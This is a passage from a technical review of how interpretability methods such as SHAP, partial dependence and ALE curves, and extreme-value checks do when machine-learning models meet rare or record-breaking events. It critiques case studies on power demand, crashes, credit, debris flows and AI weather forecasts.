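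Extending the plot can also mislead readers, because every point on the curve is an average of $N$ predictions. The curve therefore looks as reliable above the 99.9th percentile, where only 10 of the 10,000 cases lie, as it does in the middle. Like shuffling, the method can create impossible inputs. To compute a partial dependence curve for temperature at 25°C, it sets every day's temperature to 25°C but keeps the deep snowpack of the winter days. A snowmelt model might predict enormous floods for those days, which would raise the curve at a temperature where the real basin has no snow.

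Individual curves, often called individual conditional expectation curves, leave out the averaging. Each case has its own curve,

$$c_i(z)=f(z,x_{i,-j})$$

and the partial dependence curve is their average. Suppose a model converts 90% of rain into flow on soaked ground and 10% on dry ground, and the ground is soaked on one day in ten. At 100 mm of rain, partial dependence is 18 mm, although the model never predicts 18 mm for such a storm. The individual curves are at 90 mm and 10 mm, and the rare high ones are those a flood forecaster needs. Each curve still passes through combinations that may never have occurred. Marking each case's actual value on its curve shows how far the rest of the curve is from a real observation.

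Accumulated local effects stay closer to the data, as conditional replacement does. The analyst divides the feature's range into bins with edges $z_0<z_1<\dots<z_K$. Within each bin, the method moves only the cases that are already there, from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge, and records the average change in prediction. The curve adds up these changes:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_m)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\big]-\text{constant}$$

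Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in bin $k$, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data. This method uses only warm days to estimate the effect of raising the temperature to 25°C.

The method's weakness is the last bin, which is much wider than those in the middle. With 10,000 values from a standard normal distribution and 100 cases per bin, a middle bin is about 0.025 wide. The last bin runs from 2.33 to the largest value, typically around 3.85, so it is about 60 times as wide. The method compares only the two ends of each bin. If a model's output rises by 5 per unit up to 3 and then levels off, the curve from 2.33 to the largest value is a straight line with a slope of about 2.2, which hides the leveling off. Bins of equal width would show it, but the highest ones would hold too few cases. A bin 0.1 wide holds about four cases just above 3 and, on average, fewer than one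 above 3.5. Because the curve adds up changes from bin to bin, it is undetermined beyond an empty bin.

Printing $n_k$ under each stretch of the curve would alert readers to this scarcity, as would drawing more than one kind of curve. For models of severe storms and freezing roads, Flora and colleagues found that the effect curves of different methods agreed closely wherever the data covered the inputs well. Disagreement in the tail suggests that the curves depend on how each method fills gaps in the data. Agreement shows only that the curves describe the model consistently, so all three kinds could show the flat river model levelling off at 30 mm of rain without showing whether the real river does the same.

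### Comparing the model with observed outcomes

To check the model against the real river, the analyst needs recorded outcomes from cases that the model did not train on. A simple method is to sort these cases into bins by input and average the signed error, observed minus predicted, in each bin. If the original river model describes reality, the flat version underpredicts by 5 mm on days with 40 mm of rain, by 15 mm at 60 mm and by 35 mm at 100 mm. Underprediction that grows from bin to bin suggests that the model's response levels off too early. Squared errors would also grow, but they don't show whether the predictions are too low or too high.

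Suppose unpredictable variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 mm. Averaging over ten days with 40 mm of rain would give a standard error of 1.6 mm, small enough to detect the 5 mm shortfall. One such day would not be enough, because its standard error would be as large as the shortfall.

Average errors give little information about the worst floods that a given amount of rain can cause. Quantile regression estimates these by predicting a level $q$ that the outcome should exceed with a chosen probability, $1-\tau$. To do this, it penalises underestimates and overestimates unequally. At $\tau=0.99$, an estimate 1 mm below the outcome is penalised 99 times as much as one 1 mm above it.

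For very rare levels there are too few large outcomes to fit directly. Extreme quantile regression estimates a less extreme level first, such as the 95th percentile for the given inputs, and extrapolates from it. The extrapolation assumes that the excess above that level follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\gamma$:

$$Q_\tau(x)=Q_{\tau_0}(x)+\frac{\beta(x)}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right]$$

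A positive $\gamma$ gives a heavy tail and a negative one gives a tail with an upper limit. Suppose the 95th percentile of flow after a certain storm is 20 mm and the scale is 5 mm. The 99.99th percentile is then 38 mm if $\gamma=-0.2$, 51 mm if $\gamma=0$, and 82 mm if $\gamma=0.2$. These shapes can be hard to tell apart in a small sample of exceedances.

The analyst can compare such a curve with the model's own. If high quantiles of observed flow keep rising with rainfall while the model's forecasts flatten, the model may be missing something. If the model predicts quantiles, a better check is to count how many outcomes exceed them. Among 400 cases between the 95th and 99th percentiles of rainfall, about four outcomes should exceed the predicted 99th percentile of flow, and twelve would be a clear warning that the predictions are too low. Among the 10 cases above the 99.9th percentile of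 rainfall, the expected number is 0.1. Even if each of those outcomes had a 10% chance of exceeding the prediction instead of 1%, there would be a 35% chance that none did.

Another check uses tail dependence, the tendency of two quantities to be extreme together. The tail dependence coefficient is the chance that one is extreme given that the other is, as the threshold rises towards the most extreme values:

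$$\chi=\lim_{u\to1}P\big(F_Y(Y)>u\mid F_X(X)>u\big)$$

$F_X$ and $F_Y$ convert each quantity to its percentile. An analyst might take the 100 rainiest of 10,000 days and count how many are also among the 100 days of highest flow. If rain and flow were independent, the count would be about one. Repeating the count with predicted flow shows whether the model has learned the link. Predictions leave out the noise in real flows, so a good model's count should usually be at least as high as the observed one. The flat river model, whose floods depend on snowmelt, could have a much lower count than the observed one.

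This check uses only the order of the days. A model that predicted a tenth of the correct rise in flow could rank every day correctly and pass, so the signed errors are still necessary.

No finite dataset contains the limit in the formula, and assumptions about that limit can change a study's conclusions. In *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, Li and Castro-Camilo (2025) used three statistical models of how extremes at different places occur together to estimate how much human influence had changed the probability of extreme weather. In their simulations, errors in modelling this joint behaviour distorted the estimates more than errors in modelling the tail at each place. When they applied the models to climate simulations for Europe and the United States, the one that assumes dependence persists at even the most extreme levels tended to inflate the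 estimated human influence. Under the Gaussian copula, by contrast, dependence fades to nothing as events become more extreme.

### What extreme-value theory assumes and guarantees

Extreme value theory can extrapolate because it assumes that the tail settles into a stable pattern. Clémençon and Sabourin (2025), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, survey what learning algorithms can achieve under this assumption. It starts by putting all features on a common scale,

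$$V_j=\frac{1}{1-F_j(x_j)}$$

so that a value exceeded in 1% of cases becomes 100 and one exceeded in 0.1% becomes 1,000. The assumption, called regular variation, is that for any region $A$ away from the origin,

$$t\,P(V\in tA)\to\mu(A)\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

Here $tA$ is the region enlarged $t$ times and $\mu$ is a fixed measure. Far enough into the extremes, enlarging a region tenfold cuts its probability to a tenth, and the mix of combinations stays the same. For example, if rain and snowmelt both pass their 1-in-100 levels on 30% of the days on which at least one does, then both should pass their 1-in-1,000 levels on about 30% of the days on which at least one passes that higher level.

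Predicting an outcome requires further assumptions. For a yes/no outcome, such as whether a river floods, Clémençon and Sabourin assume that extreme inputs with and without the event each follow a pattern of this kind, and that neither outcome's share shrinks to zero as the inputs become more extreme. The best classifier in the limit then depends only on the proportions between the rescaled features, not their overall size, so 1-in-100 storms can provide information about 1-in-1,000 storms. A dyke that breaks only in a flood larger than any on record would violate these assumptions, and we could not detect the violation from the record.

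Ordinary training offers no guarantee for the tail, because errors there hardly affect the average error that it minimises. The methods in the survey train on the $k$ most extreme inputs instead, and their error bounds typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. What matters is therefore the number of extreme cases, however large the full dataset of $n$ cases may be. The sharpest explicit bound that Clémençon and Sabourin know of limits the gap between observed and true probabilities across a whole class of tail regions:

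$$\sup_{A}|P_n(A)-P(A)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}\left\{\sqrt{2\log\tfrac1\delta}+\sqrt{\log2+\mathcal V\log(2np+1)}+\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\right\}+\frac{2}{3n}\log\tfrac1\delta$$

The tail has probability $p$, the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, and $\mathcal V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. For straight-line classifiers with two features, $\mathcal V$ is 3. With 10,000 cases, a 1% tail and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.0104. This is more than the tail's total probability of 0.01, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate within the tail. With a million cases it falls to 0.0012, which gives the error rate within the tail to within about 12 percentage points. Such bounds cover the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

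Testing one finished model on fresh cases is easier because the bound no longer has to cover a whole class of models. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 independent tail cases are enough to estimate the model's error rate in the tail to within 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 10 cases, the margin is 43 points.

The survey's results cover classification, regression and anomaly detection on extreme inputs. Most of them leave out a bias term, which is the difference between the extremes in the data and the limiting pattern. This term vanishes only at high enough thresholds. Clémençon and Sabourin also describe guarantees for cross-validation, which estimates a model's error by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The guarantees require a bounded penalty for errors, so they exclude extreme quantile regression. They also do not prove that cross-validation estimates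 the error better than measuring it on the training data.

Training separately for the tail can still work well in practice. One system in the survey classified Amazon and Yelp reviews by transforming each text into numbers with a heavy-tailed distribution, then using one classifier for the bulk and another for the tail. It outperformed the baseline models, particularly in the tail.

### Causes that operate only in the tail

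A model can match the observed tail and still mislead someone who plans to intervene, for example by opening a floodgate, because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Causal links can also change at the extremes, and Bai, Fang and Wang (2025), in *Structural Causal Models for Extremes*, note that some are evident only there. Suppose two neighbouring rivers rise and fall together because the same rain feeds both. In a very large flood, one river spills into the other and directly raises its level. A model fitted mostly to ordinary days would have learned the effect of the shared rain and could miss the spillover. Bai and colleagues warn that causal models fitted to the bulk of the data are hard to extrapolate because only a few outliers carry information about the tail, so they define causal models for the extremes directly.

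Extremes can sometimes make causes easier to identify. Bodik and Thams (2026), in *Extreme proxies for causal identification*, consider an outcome $Y=\beta T+R$, where $\beta$ is the causal effect of $T$ and $R$ collects all other influences, including hidden ones that also affect $T$. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{Y}{T}=\beta+\frac{R}{T}$$

If $\beta=0.5$ and $R=5$, the ratio is 1.5 when $T=5$ but 0.525 when $T=200$. A very large $T$ outweighs the hidden influences, provided they are not extreme too. To check that they are not, Bodik and Thams look for another observed variable that would probably have been extreme if the hidden cause had been, and keep only the cases where that variable was ordinary.

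Their method recovered the known flow in a river network. It needs heavy tails and fails when all the variables are normally distributed, because an extreme hidden cause can then go undetected too often. Their main result also assumes that the effect of $T$ is linear, so it can't show whether a river's response levels off in storms larger than any on record.

### Models whose curves people can read and edit

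Using directly readable models, as Rudin prefers, would avoid much of this checking. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model on every input would be just as complicated as the model. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the features are meaningful quantities in a table. Under her definition, as Flora and colleagues quote it, an interpretable model may also have to obey "structural knowledge of the domain", including physical constraints, which helps with rare inputs. For example, if a model is constrained so that its predicted flow never falls as rain increases, that constraint applies at 200 mm of rain even if the data stop at 100 mm.

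Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, inspected and corrected a model that predicts lateral spreading, in which an earthquake turns wet soil almost liquid and the ground slides sideways. Their data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, of which 42% slid. The model's five features are groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river.

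An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per feature and one map per pair of features:

$$s=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),\qquad P(\text{slide})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The five curves and ten maps are the entire model, so a reader can see exactly what it calculates. Its accuracy on test sites was 0.80, somewhat lower than that of two opaque models, a random forest (0.82) and XGBoost (0.84), which adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

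Hsiao and colleagues found a curve in which the model lowered the risk of sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 m deep. This contradicts physics, because shallow groundwater wets more of the soil and should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and only two of them slid. The map for groundwater depth and shaking had a similar error where strong shaking coincided with shallow groundwater, a combination found at 35 sites, two of which slid. The error could not be detected from the model's importance scores, which ranked this map second.

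A shortage of data may not fully explain the odd curve. If each of the 21 sites had the average 42% chance of sliding, the probability of two or fewer slides would be about 1 in 700. That calculation treats the sites as independent, though, and neighbouring sites are not. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor is missing from the data, such as soil type. If so, the curve would be correct for these sites but misleading for sites with shallow groundwater and weaker soil.

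They replaced the curves for groundwater depth and shaking with smooth ones that they fitted to the stretches they trusted and that always move in the expected direction. They drew a step by hand for distance to the river. They also rewrote parts of three maps that differed too much from the new curves. This changed about 12% of the cells in the map for groundwater and shaking.

| Measure on test sites | Original model | Edited model |
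|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed slides, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One of these 109 sites, 90 m from a river, shook strongly but did not slide. The original model predicted this correctly, and its map for distance and shaking gave the site a score of −3.7. The edited map gave +3.2, and the prediction became wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original was right for the wrong physical reason and that the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Someone deciding where to build might agree, since the edited model missed slightly fewer slides, but it also produced far more false alarms.

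Plots of SHAP values were also enough to expose a fault in the opaque models, the forest and XGBoost, in which strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. The readable model's advantage was that the team could change the faulty part without retraining.

The main objection to relying on readable curves, including the edited ones, is that they can be wrong where data are absent. Hsiao and colleagues chose a smooth shape that levels off at both ends so that extreme values would not have too much influence. This is sensible for a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but the same shape would cap a flood model's predictions. The test sites also provide little evidence about the corrected part of the curve, because they come from the same earthquake and, at the training set's rate, only four or five of them would have groundwater shallower than 0.7 m. Testing whether the edited curve is better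 there would require records of many such sites, with their soil types, from other earthquakes.

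## Evidence from models applied to real rare events

Researchers who forecast power demand or weather have many more events than Hsiao and colleagues, who had data from one earthquake. Some rank features by importance on extreme cases and argue that a sensible ranking is a reason to trust the model. Others measure the model's errors on those cases, or remove the strongest events from the training data and then test the model on them.

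### Texas power demand

Winter Storm Uri caused cascading outages and more than 200 deaths in Texas in February 2021. Abubakkar and colleagues blame this partly on forecasts that underestimated demand. Their model predicts the next hour's demand from the previous 24 hours of demand, weather and calendar data. They trained it on data from 2018 to 2022, which includes Uri, chose its settings using data from 2023, and tested it on the 17,544 hours of 2024 and 2025.

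The forecast is a weighted average of two neural networks. A convolutional network, which picks up short patterns within the day, has a weight of 38%, and a Transformer, which can link hours far apart, has 62%. In training, each network minimises

$$L=L_{\text{MSE}}+0.1\,L_{\text{parabolic}}+0.05\,L_{\text{ramp}}$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalises predictions far from a curve that relates demand to temperature, and the third penalises hourly changes above about 4,800 MW, which only 0.5% of the changes in the training data exceeded.

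The team classed a reading as an extreme event if demand was more than three median absolute deviations from the median of a one-month window. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from that median. This gave 142 events. The model's average error was 2.07% on these events and 1.18% over the whole test period. The two penalties cut the root mean squared error on the events from 1,861 to 1,587 MW.

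The team then averaged absolute SHAP values separately over all test hours, normal days and flagged events.

| Feature | Rank, all hours | Rank, normal days | Rank, flagged events | Reported rise in score during events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous demand | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Air temperature | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.8× |
| Hour of day | 4 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Wind speed | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3.2× |
| Precipitation | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2.7× |

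Abubakkar and colleagues argue that this shift would help grid operators. Before paying for extra reserves, an operator needs to know why the model predicts a spike, whether the weather forecast supports it, and how uncertain the prediction is. An operator who saw SHAP values during a cold front could compare the leading features with the weather forecast, expect more uncertainty when wind has a high score, and explain the decision to colleagues. The shift also makes physical sense, because demand for heating and cooling should outweigh the daily routine in extreme weather. They add that the ranking is stable and that the temperature penalty keeps forecasts consistent with known patterns of demand. They leave a trial in a real control room to future work.

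### What the change in ranking shows

SHAP scores can change without any change in how the model responds to its inputs. In the toy river model, rain's score is twice as high on the storm day as on average, even though the model is linear. Air temperature's score in Texas could have risen in the same way, because temperatures during the events were further from average. Hour of day has no extreme values, so its score would tend to fall relative to temperature's when the weather became extreme. SHAP values also add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so choosing hours with unusual demand tends to select hours with large scores.

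Abubakkar and colleagues chose the events by demand rather than weather, so their error of 2.07% is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Their filter could also flag low demand on a mild day, or miss a heatwave that lasts for weeks, because such a heatwave raises the month's median. An earlier Transformer from members of the same team had a lower error on extreme events (1.30%) than overall (1.41%), but the team had chosen those events by a different method. Abubakkar and colleagues warn that the two sets of events are not comparable.

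The three rankings are hard to reconcile. If each event is a single hour, the events make up 0.8% of the test period, so the overall ranking should nearly match the one for normal days. But hour of day ranks second on normal days and fourth overall, behind air temperature and "feels-like" temperature. Under the averaging formula for global scores, this can happen only if all three features score within about 1.5% of one another on normal days. Alternatively, each event may have lasted many hours, although the filter flags individual readings.

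The claim of stability is based on a reported Kendall's tau of 0.91. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features in two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, so 0.91 means that about 4.5% of pairs changed order. The team redrew the 500 training examples that SHAP uses as its baseline, repeating this 20 times. They kept the same trained model and ranked features over the full test set, so the result does not show whether retraining would change the ranking or whether the ranking for the 142 events is stable.

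They report no check of faithfulness either. DeepExplainer, the version of SHAP they used, only approximates the Shapley formula. A direct check would be to change the wind speed in a flagged case and see how much the forecast changes. Feels-like temperature would have to be adjusted too, because it depends partly on wind, and changing one without the other creates weather that cannot occur.

The team write in the abstract that temperature dominates in normal operation, but in their results previous demand ranks first on normal days and air temperature ranks third. Temperature ranks first only during the extreme events. They also expect the operator's screen to show wind and precipitation as "primary drivers" in a cold front, but these features rank fourth and sixth.

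The penalties offer less protection than the team suggest. For temperatures of at least 18.5°C, the demand curve is

$$D(T)=52.4\,T^2-864.5\,T+35{,}523.9$$

At 43.1°C, the highest temperature in the data, the curve gives about 95,600 MW, but demand never exceeded 85,435 MW at any temperature. The penalty applies only to predictions more than two standard deviations from the curve, and that band may be wide enough to include the real demand. The limit on hourly changes also makes the model less likely to predict the sharpest changes that happened. Still, the measured fall in error on the flagged events is better evidence for the model than either the curve or the ranking.

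### Plausible rankings from models that miss rare events

A feature-importance ranking can look sensible even when the model detects hardly any of the rare events. In *RaX-Crash*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) predicted whether traffic collisions in New York City would cause no injury, an injury or a death. They trained their models on 20,000 collisions and tested them on the latest 5,000, from October 2025. Fewer than 0.5% of the records they used for modelling involve a death.

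| Model | Accuracy | Share of fatal collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, all collisions weighted equally | 0.790 | 0% |
| XGBoost, extra weight on rare classes | 0.783 | 7.7% |
| Random forest, extra weight on rare classes | 0.779 | 3.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0% |

The most accurate model in the table detected no fatal collisions. The two nonzero percentages match 2 of 26 and 1 of 26 deaths. For 2 of 26, a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 1% to 25%.

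For the XGBoost model, SHAP ranked the number of people involved first, followed by the share of occupants thrown from the vehicle and the hour of day. Zhu and colleagues offer the top features for policy interpretation and note that the patterns agree with earlier SHAP studies. The ranking is plausible, but it averages over all the test collisions, and only about one in 200 of these was fatal, so it mostly describes how the model separates collisions with injuries from those without. A city trying to prevent deaths would need to know which features matter in fatal collisions, and this model is a poor guide to that because it misses over 90% of them.

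Zhu and colleagues also asked small language models to write explanations of individual collisions, and checked whether these mentioned the features with the highest SHAP values. The better of the two language models had an alignment score of 0.61 out of 1. The score measures agreement between the two explanations, so it could be high even for a collision that the prediction model got wrong.

In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) examined explanations for the rare class separately. They trained a neural network to predict frost damage in Polish municipalities from weather data, using insurance claims to record when frost occurred. Frost occurred in 1% of cases. On test data, the network's F1 score, which falls with both missed events and false alarms, was 1.00 for days without frost and 0.51 for frost. If misses and false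 alarms were equally common, the network would have missed about half of the frosts and been wrong in about half of its frost warnings.

To test the explanations, the team created 100 slightly altered versions of each frost case and compared their feature rankings with the original's. They altered each case by moving it towards similar real ones, because adding random noise produced less realistic inputs and made the explanations for frost look much less stable. The average rank correlation ranged from 77% to 98% across four explanation methods, so the explanations were fairly stable, although the network often predicted frost wrongly. Vascotto and colleagues treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for trust. A method that gave every frost case the same ranking would score 100%, whether or not that ranking described the network.

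The choice of which cases to explain can leave out a model's failures. *From Black Box to Insight* (Vu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHAP as a way to make wildfire forecasts more trustworthy for emergency planners. For each model, the study explained only fires that the model had predicted correctly, to make the results consistent and reliable. The plots can help planners understand successful warnings, but they exclude every fire the model missed.

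### Different rankings from equally accurate models

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured how much retraining changes a feature-importance ranking. They trained 100 XGBoost models to predict which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers would default, changing only the random seed. The models performed about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.774 and 0.781, an example of underspecification.

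The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. By contrast, a feature showing whether the customer was using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. Lin and Wang also measured overall agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.9775. A feature's rank can therefore vary by 46 places even when overall agreement is nearly perfect. They advise lenders to be cautious about citing a feature with an unstable rank as the reason for refusing credit.

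Some inputs in these data are rare, although defaults are not, at 22% of accounts. One feature records whether a customer was eight months behind on payments in April 2005, which was true of only two of the 30,000 accounts. The feature ranked last in all 100 models, and Lin and Wang count it among the stable results. Two cases are too few for a model to learn the effect of the delay, and even a large effect on two accounts would add almost nothing to the feature's total score. Its rank is stable because the delay is so rare, and a lender should not conclude that an eight-month delay is unimportant.

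Rankings can also differ between types of model. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction*, Ledingham, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied debris flows, in which heavy rain sends mud and rock down a burned slope. Their data cover 1,550 combinations of a river basin and a storm, from 34 fires in the western United States, and 334 of the combinations produced a debris flow. The researchers compared 15 models by threat score (correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses). They then applied SHAP to four of the best, including TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of artificial datasets.

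| | Random forest | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat score | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| Rank of total storm rainfall | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of peak 15-minute rainfall | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank of peak 30-minute rainfall | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Rank of peak 60-minute rainfall | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank of soil erodibility | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The random forest and XGBoost have almost the same threat score, but their rankings of the ten features have a correlation of only 0.07. Part of the difference is harmless, because the three measures of peak rainfall are strongly correlated and all four models rely heavily on some kind of rainfall measure. But soil erodibility is largely independent of rainfall, and it still ranks anywhere from third to tenth.

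Ledingham and colleagues also checked the direction of each effect. In all four models, heavier rain, more severe burning, steeper terrain and more erodible soil raised the predicted risk, as expected from physics. They argue that this strengthens the case for using the models alongside the official US model. The check could expose a model that had learned an effect backwards, but it uses one correlation per feature over all the data, so a few reversed responses in the heaviest storms would hardly change the result.

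They did not test accuracy on extremes either. They split the records at random, so storms over the same burned area could appear in both the training and test data. They acknowledge that using the models in new regions would first require a stricter test on fires from other places.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. HRES forecast the records better, although AI models beat physics-based ones on many standard benchmarks. The data for 2020 included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. The number of independent events is far smaller, because one heatwave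 can break records at many neighbouring places.

In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang attributes the result to the models' training data, which cover 1979 to 2017. He says the models are limited to extremes already observed, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), his co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events until AI models improve. The team's proposed improvements include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics.

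Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison involves two kinds of forecast. HRES simulates one possible outcome, whereas AI models trained to minimise squared error predict the average of the possible outcomes, which rarely reaches a record. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, outcomes pass the threshold for the top 5% in 5% of cases, but even the perfect forecast of the average passes it in only 0.2%. An AI model that predicts too few records therefore doesn't necessarily have a ceiling on the values it can predict.

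*Turning Up the Heat* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It describes forecasts of US heatwaves that were mostly too cold, with larger errors from Pangu-Weather than from GraphCast. The cold bias also appeared in years the models had trained on, so a lack of similar training examples cannot be the whole cause.

The objection explains less about the size of the errors. Wessel and colleagues compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. When a heat record occurred, HRES predicted a higher temperature than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower error. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation that does not shrink towards an average. But if HRES were a random draw from a correct ensemble, it would be above the average only about half the time, even when a record occurred, and its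 mean squared error would be larger than the average's. Either HRES must have contained extra information about the records, or the ensemble must have been too cold. The same team also found that observed temperatures were above the whole ensemble far more often than below it, which supports the second possibility.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models that produce ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's ensemble, both in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't. The first two columns of results are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all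 the lead times they tested.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records | Observed records per forecast record | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both AI models predicted when records would be broken better than the raw and corrected ECMWF forecasts did. The corrected forecast missed about as few records as the AI models, but only because it predicted too many, so counting missed records alone would have hidden its false alarms. In London on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was higher than every member of the raw ensemble had predicted three and a half days earlier.

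These records can fall within the range of a model's training data. A March temperature can break a city's March record and still be lower than thousands of summer temperatures in the training data. A model trained on years after 2017 could also have learned from similar heat in those years. The results show that AI models can forecast local records well, but they are weaker evidence of how well the models forecast temperatures higher than any in the training data.

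The choice of reference data can reverse the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) repeats the comparison for 2020 with HRES and the same three AI models. For heat and cold records, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but HRES had the lowest errors when judged against its own starting conditions. For wind records, HRES had lower errors than the AI models with every combination of reference data. The paper concludes that the benchmark does not show that AI models are generally unable to extrapolate.

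A forecast that is consistently too weak may still contain useful information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares models by their potential, meaning how well they could predict extremes if users made the best use of the forecasts. In most cases the AI models had more potential than the physics-based one. A version of Pangu-Weather scored better than HRES on record winds, although AI models had larger wind errors in *Beyond the record*. Both findings can be true if the model predicts winds that are too low but still ranks the windy days correctly. The skill of every model, including the AI models, fell sharply at the highest temperature thresholds.

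Results also vary by event. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed earlier studies in which AI models predicted cyclone tracks better than HRES and did well on the North American winter storm of 2021. The models did worse than physics-based forecasts on cyclone intensity and on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021.

More recent AI models have done better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three AI ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on ECMWF's ensemble proportionally more near cyclones than globally. But their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on ECMWF's newer data. If the training data understate a storm's peak winds, forecasts that reproduce those data will understate them too, however many storms the data contain.

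### Removing extremes from the training data

Testing a model on a record-breaking event doesn't show how much the model learned from similar events at other places or times. Researchers can control for this by removing the strongest events from the training data and testing the model on them. Comparing this model with one of the same design trained on all the data shows how much the missing events mattered.

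In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) withheld the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cites this study and work by Zhang and colleagues for the concern that AI forecasts succeed mainly in conditions well represented in the training data.

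A model may also transfer what it has learned about extreme weather in one region to another. Sun's follow-up study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, also cited in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), uses the term "translocation" for this in its title, as opposed to extrapolation. Translocation might be enough to forecast rain in a desert city when such rain is common in the tropics, but not to forecast a storm stronger than any on record anywhere.

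Like the network tested on Hurricane Harvey, the Mississippi flood model could extrapolate to a larger flood than any in its training data, but only after training on all the data from 2002 and 2008. Its design did not change, so the improvement came from the additional data.

The Swiss flood network's training data included a flow far above the highest flow it can predict, so training a model on an extreme event does not guarantee that the model can reproduce it. The evidence for this limit is much stronger than for the one Zhang suggests in weather models, because the evidence from the flood network does not depend on forecast errors.

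### Whether a ranking predicts error on rare events

A feature ranking would be useful evidence about rare events if models with sensible rankings made smaller errors on those events than models with odd rankings. Testing this requires many models, each with a ranking and a measured error on the same rare cases. The Texas, crash, credit, debris-flow and frost studies don't report such a test. Vu and colleagues could not have used their explanations for this test because they explained only correct predictions.

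Some of the teams already had much of what they needed to compare feature rankings with model errors on rare events. Abubakkar and colleagues calculated SHAP values separately for their two neural networks, which had errors of 3.48% and 2.61% on the flagged events, but they published only the combined rankings. Zhu and colleagues had one XGBoost model that found no fatal collisions and another that found a few. If the two models had nearly the same ranking, a reader could not have used it to tell which one found none. Lin and Wang had 100 rankings, which they could have compared with each model's errors on the customers with the longest payment delays.

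The debris-flow results show that feature-importance rankings can differ greatly between models with almost equal threat scores. A ranking could still be related to a model's errors in the most severe storms, since models with equal overall scores can differ in those errors. To test this, researchers would need to measure the errors in severe storms separately and check whether using the ranking predicts them better than overall accuracy alone.

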